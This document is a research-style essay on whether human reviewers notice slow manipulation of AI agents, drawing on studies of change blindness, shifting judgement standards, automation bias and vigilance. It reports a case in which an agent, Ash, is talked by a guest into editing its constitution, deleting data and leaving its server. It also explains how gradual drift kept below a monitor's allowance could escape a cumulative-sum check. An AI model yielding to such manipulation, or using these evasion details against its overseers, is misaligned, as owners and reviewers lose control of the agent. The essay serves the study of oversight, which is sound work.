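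Companies can choose to put responsibility somewhere else. Brandwine says that at Amazon, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. But the person closest to a failure can still take the blame. According to Wharton, Amazon attributed one of its outages to an engineer who followed an agent's inaccurate advice, not to faulty AI-generated code. The agent had taken the advice from an outdated internal wiki.

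Unfair blame weakens the argument that accountability makes people more careful, because punishing someone for a problem they couldn't have seen won't help the next reviewer see it. But unfair blame isn't evidence that reviewers miss manipulation.

### Where the two sides disagree

Neither Green nor Mitchell and colleagues want to simply remove human oversight. Green accepts that it might improve, but wants agencies to show evidence that it works before they adopt an algorithm. Their disagreement with supporters of human review is largely about these questions of fact:

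- Do reviewers notice when an agent's behaviour changes in small steps?
- Can people recognise manipulation when they read it?
- How long do people keep reading carefully through long transcripts and repeated requests for approval?
- Do reviewers trust an agent's actions and explanations too much?
- How much can reviewers catch when manipulation is rare and there are many transcripts to read?
- Does software that reads transcripts first help reviewers find manipulation, or does it make them less careful?
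- Do organisations give agents more freedom because a person is reviewing them?

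## Whether people notice change that comes in small steps

Whether a reviewer notices gradual change depends partly on what they compare each action with. Suppose we could score how far an agent's behaviour is from its baseline, where 0 means it follows its instructions exactly and 1 means it has abandoned them. Someone manipulates the agent so that its score rises by 0.05 at each step, and the reviewer reacts only to differences greater than 0.2.

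If the reviewer compares each step with the one before, the difference is always 0.05 and they never react, even though the agent has completely abandoned its instructions after twenty steps. If the same reviewer, with the same sensitivity, compares each step with the baseline, they object at step 5, a quarter of the way through, when the difference reaches 0.25. The difference of 0.20 at step 4 is just too small for them to react.

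### Adding up small deviations

Real reviewers also misjudge how large a difference is. Suppose their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 0.05. A reviewer who compares each step with the one before will then overestimate the difference enough to react about once in 740 steps. A reviewer who compares each step with the baseline has a 50% chance of reacting at step 4 and an 84% chance at step 5.

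A reviewer who sees only one step at a time could be more suspicious and object to any apparent difference above 0.11. They would then object to the manipulated agent after about nine steps on average. But they would also object about once every 72 steps to an agent that wasn't changing, which would mean a lot of false alarms in a task with hundreds of steps.

Keeping a running total works better. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way to detect small but lasting changes in the quality of a factory's output, which statisticians now call the cumulative-sum test. To use it on an agent, the reviewer would estimate how far the agent moved from its baseline at each step, subtract a small allowance, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. If it passes a set limit, the reviewer objects. In symbols, the total after step *t* is

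*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the estimated movement at that step and *k* is the allowance. In this example the allowance is 0.025, half of the movement per step that the reviewer wants to catch, and the limit is 0.2. With some invented estimates for the manipulated agent, the total grows like this:

| Step | Estimated movement | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.065 |
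| 2 | −0.02 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.200 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.240 |

No single estimate comes close to 0.2, and at two of the steps the agent seems to move back towards its instructions. The total still passes the limit at step 8. If the agent weren't moving, the reviewer's errors would tend to cancel out, and the allowance would keep bringing the total back to zero. With these settings, the test takes about eight steps on average to catch the manipulation and raises a false alarm about once in 340 harmless steps. The test is slightly faster than the more suspicious reviewer and raises about a fifth as many false alarms.

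A manipulator who knew the allowance could move the agent by less than 0.025 at a time and usually go undetected for a long time, though they would need more than 40 steps to cover the distance that previously took 20. A more serious problem is that the test assumes the reviewer's errors are independent. If the agent gives a good reason for each concession and the reviewer accepts it every time, the reviewer will estimate each movement as zero, and the total will stay at zero. People also don't keep running totals in their heads, so someone would have to write the scores down or have software do it.

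### Approving steps and reading both ends

Live approval is the form of review most exposed to this problem. The reviewer sees one proposed action at a time and can most easily compare it with the last action they approved. Each approval may also make the next one easier to give, since refusing would suggest that the previous decision was a mistake. If so, the reviewer experiences a mild version of the same commitment escalation as the agent.

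Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can compare its beginning and end. Ash began by helping people on Chris's server and ended by refusing to help them and agreeing to leave, because a guest had told it to. The reader can see from this that something went wrong without having to decide whether the apology was reasonable or whether one deletion was proportionate. They can then read backwards to find out where it went wrong, though knowing the ending may make the earlier steps look more obviously wrong than they did at the time.

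Reviewers can easily lose this advantage. If they read from start to finish, they see the changes in the same small steps as the agent did, with the same explanations. They also need a reliable copy of the baseline, because anyone who compared Ash's behaviour with the latest version of its edited constitution would have found that they matched.

Comparing an agent's actions with the baseline can also cause false alarms, because agents often change tasks for good reasons. An owner might ask an agent to research conference venues and then, two hours later, to email the speakers. The agent's later actions would look very different from its first ones. Reviewers should compare the agent's actions with what its owner has allowed, including any later permissions, and not just with what the agent did at the start.

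All of this assumes that people compare each step with the one before it rather than with a fixed standard. If reviewers used a fixed standard, a harmful action would look equally wrong however the agent had arrived at it. Several experiments are relevant to this assumption, though none used agents' transcripts.

### Gradual changes in pictures

People can be bad at noticing changes in what they are looking at, a failure psychologists call change blindness. If a blank screen replaces a photograph for about a tenth of a second and the photograph comes back with a large object altered, viewers often miss the difference. A sudden change normally creates a flicker that draws the eye, but the blank screen hides that flicker.

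Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, changed a picture slowly instead of interrupting it with a blank screen. People still missed large changes, and in one of the two experiments they noticed fewer than they did with the blank screen. A slow enough change seems to produce no flicker to draw the viewer's eye to it.

These experiments show that people can miss a large, central change in plain view if it happens slowly. They are only an analogy for reading transcripts, because readers don't rely on flicker to notice a change and can scroll back to the early part of the conversation, whereas viewers in the experiments can no longer see the earlier picture by the time they see the later one. The analogy is closest for a person watching an agent live, who has to remember how the conversation began.

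### Gradual cheating, and a result that didn't hold up

An experiment on dishonesty was much more like the reviewer's task. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with somebody's estimate of how much money was in it. Participants could reject each estimate, or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

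In the first study, 76 participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in a jar, which always held about $10. Half saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the group that saw the jump.

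Participants had a financial reason to overlook inflated estimates. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved and risked a $5 penalty only if a random check, done one time in ten, caught them. In the fourth study, 65 people instead earned $1 for each estimate they judged correctly. They approved far fewer inflated estimates, but still approved more after a gradual rise (19%) than after a jump (3%).

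Another of the studies suggested that people's own sense of how much money was in the jar had shifted. After twelve rounds of judging, participants estimated the amount themselves and earned more if they were accurate. The average estimate was $11.14 among those who had seen the gradual rise and $10.23 among those who had seen the jump.

Nobody should rely on these results as evidence that reviewers miss slow manipulation or that they catch it. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. If the results were sound, they would be the best evidence that reviewers miss slow manipulation. They would also be somewhat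 reassuring, because people with an incentive to detect inflated estimates rejected about four in five of them even after a gradual rise.

The same web page records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that Bazerman never had the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. This matters because *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) introduced a series of blog posts with evidence of fraud in four papers she co-authored. The penny-jar paper was not one of them, so this evidence does not show that anyone invented its data.

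The failed replication leaves open whether people notice gradual cheating as readily as sudden cheating. Anyone who cites this paper to argue that reviewers can't catch slow manipulation is relying on a result that one of its authors has abandoned.

### When a reviewer's standard moves

People may also change what they count as a problem as problems become more or less common. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of this with Harvard students. In the simplest study, 21 participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

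The effect persisted when the experimenters warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked them to be consistent. Offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people reduced it only somewhat.

The effect also extended to moral judgements. In the seventh study, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were harmless, such as listing cities to visit. Others were clearly unethical, and others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

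A reviewer who reads many transcripts, few of which contain manipulation, is in a similar position. Going by these studies, the reviewer's idea of manipulation would widen until they flagged borderline conversations they would once have passed. This would raise the false-alarm rate and might also raise the hit rate.

Within a single manipulated transcript, by contrast, questionable actions become more common as the conversation goes on. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots. In a study with 22 students, some saw blue dots rise from 6% to 50% of the dots shown, and those students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. A reviewer who behaved the same way would become more lenient as the agent became more compliant. But a few students judging coloured dots are weak evidence about how someone would review an agent's emails, and the ethics-board study did not include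 a version in which unethical proposals became more common.

One result counts against the idea that small steps are what matter. In a study with 37 students, Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some participants and all at once for others. Both groups shifted their standard for what counted as blue, and the shifts did not differ significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and it varied how common blue dots were, not how blue each dot was. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's standard could move after a sudden change as well as a slow one.

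#### What feedback does

Levari and colleagues never told their participants whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online, with and without feedback after each answer, and analysed results from 51 people (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). The share of blue dots fell in one step from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the borderline dots blue, as in the earlier study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue.

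Participants' ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, with or without feedback. Only their threshold for saying "blue" moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and so say "blue" less.

Transcript reviewers probably hear more about their false alarms than about their misses. When they flag a harmless conversation, the person whose work they interrupted may complain, but they may never learn that they passed a manipulated one. This would push them towards flagging less, without making them any worse at recognising manipulation when they look for it. Telling reviewers about the cases they missed could correct the imbalance, but the organisation would have to know which cases those were.

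#### Judging by what came before

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, discusses a leading explanation for the shifting standard, which is that people judge an item partly by where it ranks among others they have seen recently. When most of the dots are purple, one in the middle of the range ranks among the bluest, so it looks blue. This resembles the reviewer in the arithmetic who compares each step with the one before, except that here people compare each item with a whole run of recent ones.

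The explanation implies that the mix of examples matters, and some evidence supports this. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect shrank or disappeared when Levari added more extreme examples of the category that was becoming rare. Keeping clear examples in view might similarly help prevent a reviewer's standard from shifting, and an organisation could test this on its own reviewers.

Albrecht and Spektor also doubt that the effect is universal. In judgements of body size, for example, it appeared for women's bodies but not for men's, which a simple ranking of recent examples doesn't explain. So the effect may not appear in judgements about agents, where reviewers bring their own expectations about what an agent should do.

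### Doctors and an AI that got worse

The experiment closest to reviewing an AI system is also the most recent. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 participants noticed an AI becoming less and less reliable. They recruited the participants between October 2023 and May 2024 and published the results in November 2026.

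Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings through headphones, watched a visual display of the sound, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer every time. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had actually set its answers in advance. It was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra sign that something was broken.

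Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the recording. The others had to classify it on their own first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before the AI can influence them.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Those who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate on their own at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. But by the end, these participants became less accurate after seeing the recommendations, because they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

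In the last block, participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, which is a form of automation bias. Participants did become less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before.

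After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

#### Noticing errors without noticing the decline

Participants were better at judging individual recordings than at noticing the overall trend. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct whenever they rejected its advice. They did so 58% of the time, yet few reported that the AI had become less reliable. They seem to have treated its errors as separate disagreements rather than as signs that it was failing.

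In slow manipulation, each step can look acceptable, so a reviewer may have no individual errors to find and must rely on seeing the trend. Most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants missed the trend, even though they also had individual errors to notice.

#### How much the experiment can tell us about reviewers

Schlicker and colleagues call all their participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, 40% were doctors in residency training, and only 23% were experienced doctors. Accounting for experience did not change the main results. The sample was small, though, so the share of people who would report a decline unprompted could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%.

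Participants were asked to classify heart sounds, not to watch for a failing AI, so a reviewer whose job is to look for drift might do better. Participants also heard the recordings one after another, with no record of the AI's earlier answers to compare with the later ones. In that respect they were more like people giving live approval than people reading a transcript afterwards.

The 37.5% figure may be too high, because asking people whether a system changed can prompt some of them to say that it did. The experiment had no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable, so it gives something like a hit rate for noticing the decline but no false-alarm rate.

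The experiment also had no group whose AI failed suddenly, so it can't show that a gradual decline is harder to notice than an abrupt one. The decline was steep by the standards of slow manipulation. The AI's error rate rose from 10% to 40% between the first block and the second, and the whole decline took 40 recordings. If most people miss a change that large, they might be even more likely to miss a smaller one spread over weeks, though they would also have more chances to notice it.

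Counting errors would have exposed the problem early. The AI made five errors in its first 20 cases, and an AI that was really 96% accurate would make five or more in 20 only about once in a thousand times. The participants couldn't count the errors because they didn't know the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect such failures, using tools that track a system's results across many patients. A company that runs an agent could track its behaviour in a similar way. But while a hospital can eventually check a diagnosis against what was wrong with the patient, slow manipulation may produce no wrong answer to count until the harm has happened, so the company would have to measure how far the agent had moved from its baseline.

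## Whether people can recognise manipulation when they read it

A reviewer with the whole transcript, a reliable copy of the baseline and enough time to read both still has to recognise that a user was manipulating the agent rather than just complaining, asking for help or changing their mind.

Reviewers need at least three skills to recognise manipulation, though researchers often treat them as one. They may have to name a tactic when told to look for one, or notice one while reading for another reason, such as checking that the agent finished its work. To work out what needs repairing, they also have to find the turn at which the conversation went wrong. Many researchers have measured how well people name tactics. A few have measured how often people notice them unprompted, mostly by testing the targets of the manipulation. Hardly anyone seems to have measured whether readers can find the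 turn where the conversation went wrong.

### Telling lies from truth

Most research on how well people spot deceit is about lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. On average, people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. A reviewer with those rates would flag manipulated transcripts only slightly more often than harmless ones.

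Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Bond and DePaulo were themselves reluctant to say that people are simply bad at detecting lies. The judges had a modest ability to tell lies from truths, but the standardised effect size was larger than about 60% of those in meta-analyses of social psychology.

Researchers also dispute why people do so poorly. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses, and the results pointed mainly to a lack of reliable signs. Training can correct reviewers who look for the wrong signs, but it can't do much if there are few reliable signs to find.

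A reviewer probably loses little by reading a transcript instead of watching a person. A transcript doesn't show the nervousness or lack of eye contact that people around the world associate with lying (Levine, 2018), but what someone says seems to be more useful than how they look. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see.

The 54% figure may also underestimate reviewers' accuracy. The judges saw a stranger briefly, in real time, without training or aids, and the meta-analysis left out studies in which the two people already knew each other. A reviewer can reread a message, open a file or phone the person who supposedly made a request.

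A manipulator doesn't have to lie. Alex's campaign against Ash began with a true complaint, that Ash had named him without asking. A reviewer who could detect every lie would still have had to decide whether Alex's demands were reasonable.

### Agreeing on what counts as manipulation

Studies of written dialogue are closer to a reviewer's job. Researchers ask people to read conversations and label them, so that the labelled examples can be used to train or test software that detects manipulation. Usually nobody can check what the speakers intended, so the researchers measure how often readers agree with each other.

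Two people who label conversations at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of conversations on which readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic for which 1 and 0 have the same meanings.

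Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, trained 17 students to label dialogues from film scripts, with three students reading each one. Their kappa for whether a dialogue contained manipulation was 0.596. About 70% of the 4,000 dialogues were labelled "manipulative", and two readers who applied that label at random 70% of the time would agree on 58% of dialogues. A kappa of 0.596 therefore means that two readers agreed on about 83%.

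How often two readers disagree limits how accurate they can be. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 17% of dialogues, their average error rate must be at least 8.5%, and it could be much higher, because they can also make the same mistake.

These students had an easier job than a reviewer would. The dialogues averaged 6.5 utterances, and Wang and colleagues had used software to select ones that contained typical manipulative phrases or seemed likely to involve manipulation. Screenwriters also usually want the audience to notice what a character is doing, whereas someone manipulating an agent over two hundred messages wants to go unnoticed.

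Other studies have used different material. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students read conversations among several people, and *CLAIM* (2025) covers courtroom dialogue. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two graduate students labelled conversations with a packet of supporting evidence available. The most relevant material is in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which uses transcripts of AI agents trying to influence one another.

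| Source | What people read | What they judged | Agreement (kappa or alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Conversations with supporting evidence | The kind of manipulation | 0.782 |
| Wang and colleagues | Short film dialogues | Whether there was manipulation | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Conversations among several people | Whether there was manipulation, and which techniques | 0.429 |
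| *CLAIM* | Courtroom dialogue | Which techniques a speaker used | 0.41 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Transcripts of AI agents | Whether an agent tried to persuade, refused and so on | 0.27 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Transcripts of AI agents | Whether a scoring system had labelled the tactics correctly | 0.14 |

These readers can't be ranked by skill because the questions they answered differ too much. The two graduate students, for instance, had the same evidence as the original labellers, so their score shows that others can reproduce the labels but doesn't show that the students would have spotted the manipulation unaided. The score is at least encouraging for reviewers who know the background to a conversation.

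Two people read each of 53 agent transcripts and judged the scoring system's labels. They agreed on 76% of their verdicts, which is discouraging because the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

Some of the arguments were about commitment, the tactic behind commitment escalation. The scoring system applied that label to statements such as "you already classified". It also applied the social engineering label to an agent's move to make a decision visible to managers. Human readers rejected about a third of the labels for commitment, social engineering and manipulation, and about a fifth of those for the other tactics.

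Commitment escalation works by reminding someone of what they have already agreed to, but colleagues also do this routinely. A reviewer can't tell the two apart by studying the sentence more carefully. They need to know whether the agent should have agreed in the first place, which they can check against the baseline.

The students in *SELF-PERCEPT* found manipulation fairly easy to label when it involved anger or shaming, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Alex relied heavily on accusation, and some of his accusations were fair.

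Even when reviewers correctly label a conversation as manipulative, they may not be able to tell whether the manipulation worked. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded how far 1,035 people changed their beliefs while talking to a chatbot, which in some conversations had a hidden aim. They then had GPT-4o score the conversations using several published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The result may not hold for human reviewers judging the manipulation of an agent, because the study measured changes in people's beliefs and used a model to score the conversations. If it does hold, a reviewer will learn more from what the agent did than from counting the user's tactics.

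### Noticing it without being told to look

People can be good at finding a manipulative tactic when they are looking for it and still miss it when they are busy with another task. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) collected evidence on both using the same conversations. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

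Two coders used written definitions to judge a random sample of 150 replies, without knowing which were supposed to be manipulative. Each flagged 45 of the 51 manipulative replies (88%) and 2 of the 99 neutral ones (2%). The participants could click a flag next to any message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants who received no help flagged 3.7% of manipulative replies on average, and those who had read a briefing on the tactics beforehand flagged about 10%.

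The instruction to look explains at most part of this gap. The coders were the study's two lead authors, so they knew the tactics far better than most people. The participants were the targets of the manipulation and had a trip to plan. Some may have noticed a tactic without bothering to click.

A reviewer is somewhere in between. They aren't the target and are supposed to look for problems, but they may mainly care whether the agent did its job, and nobody has told them which tactics to expect. Their hit rate could be anywhere between 4% and 88%, which is too wide a range to plan around.

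The 88% also applies only to manipulation visible in a single reply, because the coders saw each reply with just the user's message before it. They had some trouble with what the study calls sneaking, in which the chatbot brings up a topic the user never raised and presents it as if it followed naturally. One coder categorised five of the eight examples correctly and the other seven. Sneaking is the tactic most like slow manipulation, but eight examples is a very small sample.

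How often people notice manipulation also depends on how subtle it is. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, first tested a manipulative chatbot on 12 people, who often noticed the manipulation without help. The researchers therefore made it subtler for their main experiment, in which 488 people asked the chatbot for advice. Those who received no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief that the chatbot was secretly promoting. They also trusted its intentions considerably more than people who received warnings did.

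One of the 12 people in the trial said they could feel the chatbot "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A reviewer who had that feeling could stop and check the agent's files without naming the tactic. This person would fail a test that gives credit only for naming the tactic correctly.

Asking people afterwards what they noticed is a poor way to measure whether they recognised manipulation. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and only 79.1% recalled this later. Among participants who saw no label identifying the chatbot as an AI, 29.5% said they had seen one. A reviewer who claims to have doubted a transcript all along may also be misremembering, so an organisation should count the flags that reviewers raised at the time.

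### Finding the turn

The closest evidence on whether people can find the point where a conversation turns bad comes from a study that asked them to predict it. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely, some of which ended with one editor personally attacking another. It paired each discussion that ended in an attack with one from the same page that stayed civil. Volunteers saw only the opening comment and first reply from both, and were asked which would end in an attack. Three volunteers voted on each of 100 pairs, and the majority was right 72% of the time.

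Guessing would have given 50%, so people have some ability to anticipate what is coming. But a majority vote is usually more accurate than one voter. If the three volunteers erred independently and each was right with probability *p*, the majority would be right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is 72% when *p* is about 0.65. Their errors were probably not fully independent, so a single volunteer's accuracy was likely between 65% and 72%.

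The volunteers also knew that exactly one discussion in each pair would go wrong. A reviewer has a single transcript with nothing to compare it to, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

The signs may not carry over to manipulation either, because they are signs of hostility and a manipulator can be charming. Wikipedia discussions that ended in an attack were more likely to begin with blunt questions or remarks aimed at "you", while those that stayed civil had more greetings, thanks and cautious phrasing. The researcher who suggested writing a constitution with Ash opened with an offer to collaborate, which on Wikipedia would have suggested that the discussion would stay civil.

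Predicting an attack from the first two comments is a different task from reading a long transcript and finding where the conversation went wrong. Wang and colleagues let their students highlight passages they considered manipulative, but used the highlights to help review the students' work.

A proper test would also need an agreed answer about which turn was decisive. In Ash's case, one careful reader might choose the turn where Ash showed Alex the whole document, and another might choose the turn where Ash deleted details about people who hadn't complained. Both choices are defensible, because slow manipulation may have no single decisive turn.

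### Why the signs look obvious afterwards

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people descriptions of unfamiliar events and telling some of them how the events turned out. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description were relevant.

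Grooming a child for sexual abuse resembles slow manipulation because the abuser can build trust through steps that each look kind. Someone who reads the chats already knowing that the adult was an abuser may find an early compliment or offer of help sinister, and conclude that anyone would have seen the danger.

Hindsight bias makes incident reports poor evidence that a reviewer would have caught the manipulation. The writer knows what happened and picks the few messages that led to it out of hundreds. For example, the published account of Ash and Alex reduces a long exchange to a series of escalating demands. A reviewer at the time would have seen those demands mixed in with ordinary messages, without knowing that Ash would agree to leave its own server.

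Incident reports also leave out the harmless conversations that showed the same signs, so they can suggest a warning sign's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate. If eight out of ten incidents began with a complaint about an agent's mistake, complaints would look like a strong warning sign, but they would be useless if eight out of ten harmless conversations began the same way. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each failed discussion with a civil one. Among the discussions that people and software misjudged, they found some that seemed to be heading for an attack until a level-headed editor calmed things down.

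A reviewer reading a transcript after the fact is right to use its ending as evidence. But if that reviewer recognises the manipulation, it does not show that someone would have recognised it while approving the agent's actions one at a time, or while reading a transcript that doesn't include the harm because it happened later or elsewhere.

### Whether the same arguments persuade the reader

The reviewer reads the same messages that the manipulator wrote to persuade the agent. If those messages are convincing, the reviewer may decide that the agent was right to give way.

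In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to repeated persuasion, some of it deceptive. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew the advice might not be helpful.

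People taking the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Bad advice therefore misleads people even when they know it may be bad and lose money by following it.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, participants went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with humans. The gap narrowed by about a point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was clear when Claude argued for wrong answers, but not statistically significant when it argued for right ones.

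Participants also seemed to learn from recognising Claude's bad advice. Liu and colleagues looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, these people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human persuaders, the rate barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers used people's confidence to infer that they had recognised bad advice.

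This is moderately good news for reviewers, because someone who finds one false claim in a transcript may read the rest more sceptically, and a long manipulation gives them more chances to find one. But the quiz takers could recognise bad advice because they sometimes knew the answer. A reviewer needs something equally reliable to check claims against, such as a list of who may give the agent orders. If every step comes with a plausible reason that the reviewer can't check, they may never find the false claim that would make them more sceptical.

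A reviewer reading a transcript also has the advantage of not talking to the manipulator, since Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard whoever they are talking to as honest. That advantage shrinks in live approval, where the agent may repeat the manipulator's reasons as its own.

There is some evidence that people and agents fall for manipulation in different ways. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested both on web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design. One agent agreed to personalised advertising because a misleading question made it seem mandatory. Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and sometimes recognised it but finished the task anyway. People more often gave in because of mental shortcuts and the habit of clicking "accept".

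When people supervised an agent and could step in at any time, the pair avoided more of the manipulation than the agent did alone. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a person watching a manipulated agent, and it supports the claim that a human reader catches some of what an agent misses. But the manipulation was in the layout and wording of web pages, where a supervisor could see it all at once. Even so, the pair fell for some of the manipulative designs, and supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

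## Whether attention lasts through long transcripts and repeated approvals

A reviewer who can recognise manipulation still has to be paying attention when it appears. Slow manipulation may appear hours into a conversation, or after dozens of approvals for ordinary commands. By then the reviewer may be tired, or may have learned from months of harmless requests to approve without reading. Rest should relieve the tiredness but may not change the habit.

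### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring.

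Mackworth gave people a simpler version of the job. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

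Psychologists have since found this vigilance decrement in hundreds of experiments. The decline usually levels off after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) compares early results from different laboratories. In one, people's hit rate fell from about 85% to 75%, and in two others it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

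A half-hour break fully restored performance in Mackworth's test. Mackworth also telephoned some participants after an hour to urge them to try harder, and they improved sharply. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because another group did not improve when he warned them to be especially alert at certain moments.

### Exhaustion or boredom

Part of the decline seems to be a shift in people's threshold for reporting a signal, as in the experiments with coloured dots. In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which suggests that people start to want more evidence before they report a signal. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1978 analysis of 30 studies which suggests that the threshold rises because people start out expecting more signals than there are, then learn how rare signals are.

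A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that people's ability to detect signals can also decline, particularly when the task is demanding. Some researchers now think part of this apparent decline comes from lapses, when the person isn't paying attention at all. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which can look like a loss of ability in the usual statistics.

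Psychologists also disagree about why attention fades. Some think watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources (the overload account). Grier et al. (2003) point out that people rate these dull tasks as high in mental workload. Others think the task is so monotonous that people's minds drift (the underload account).

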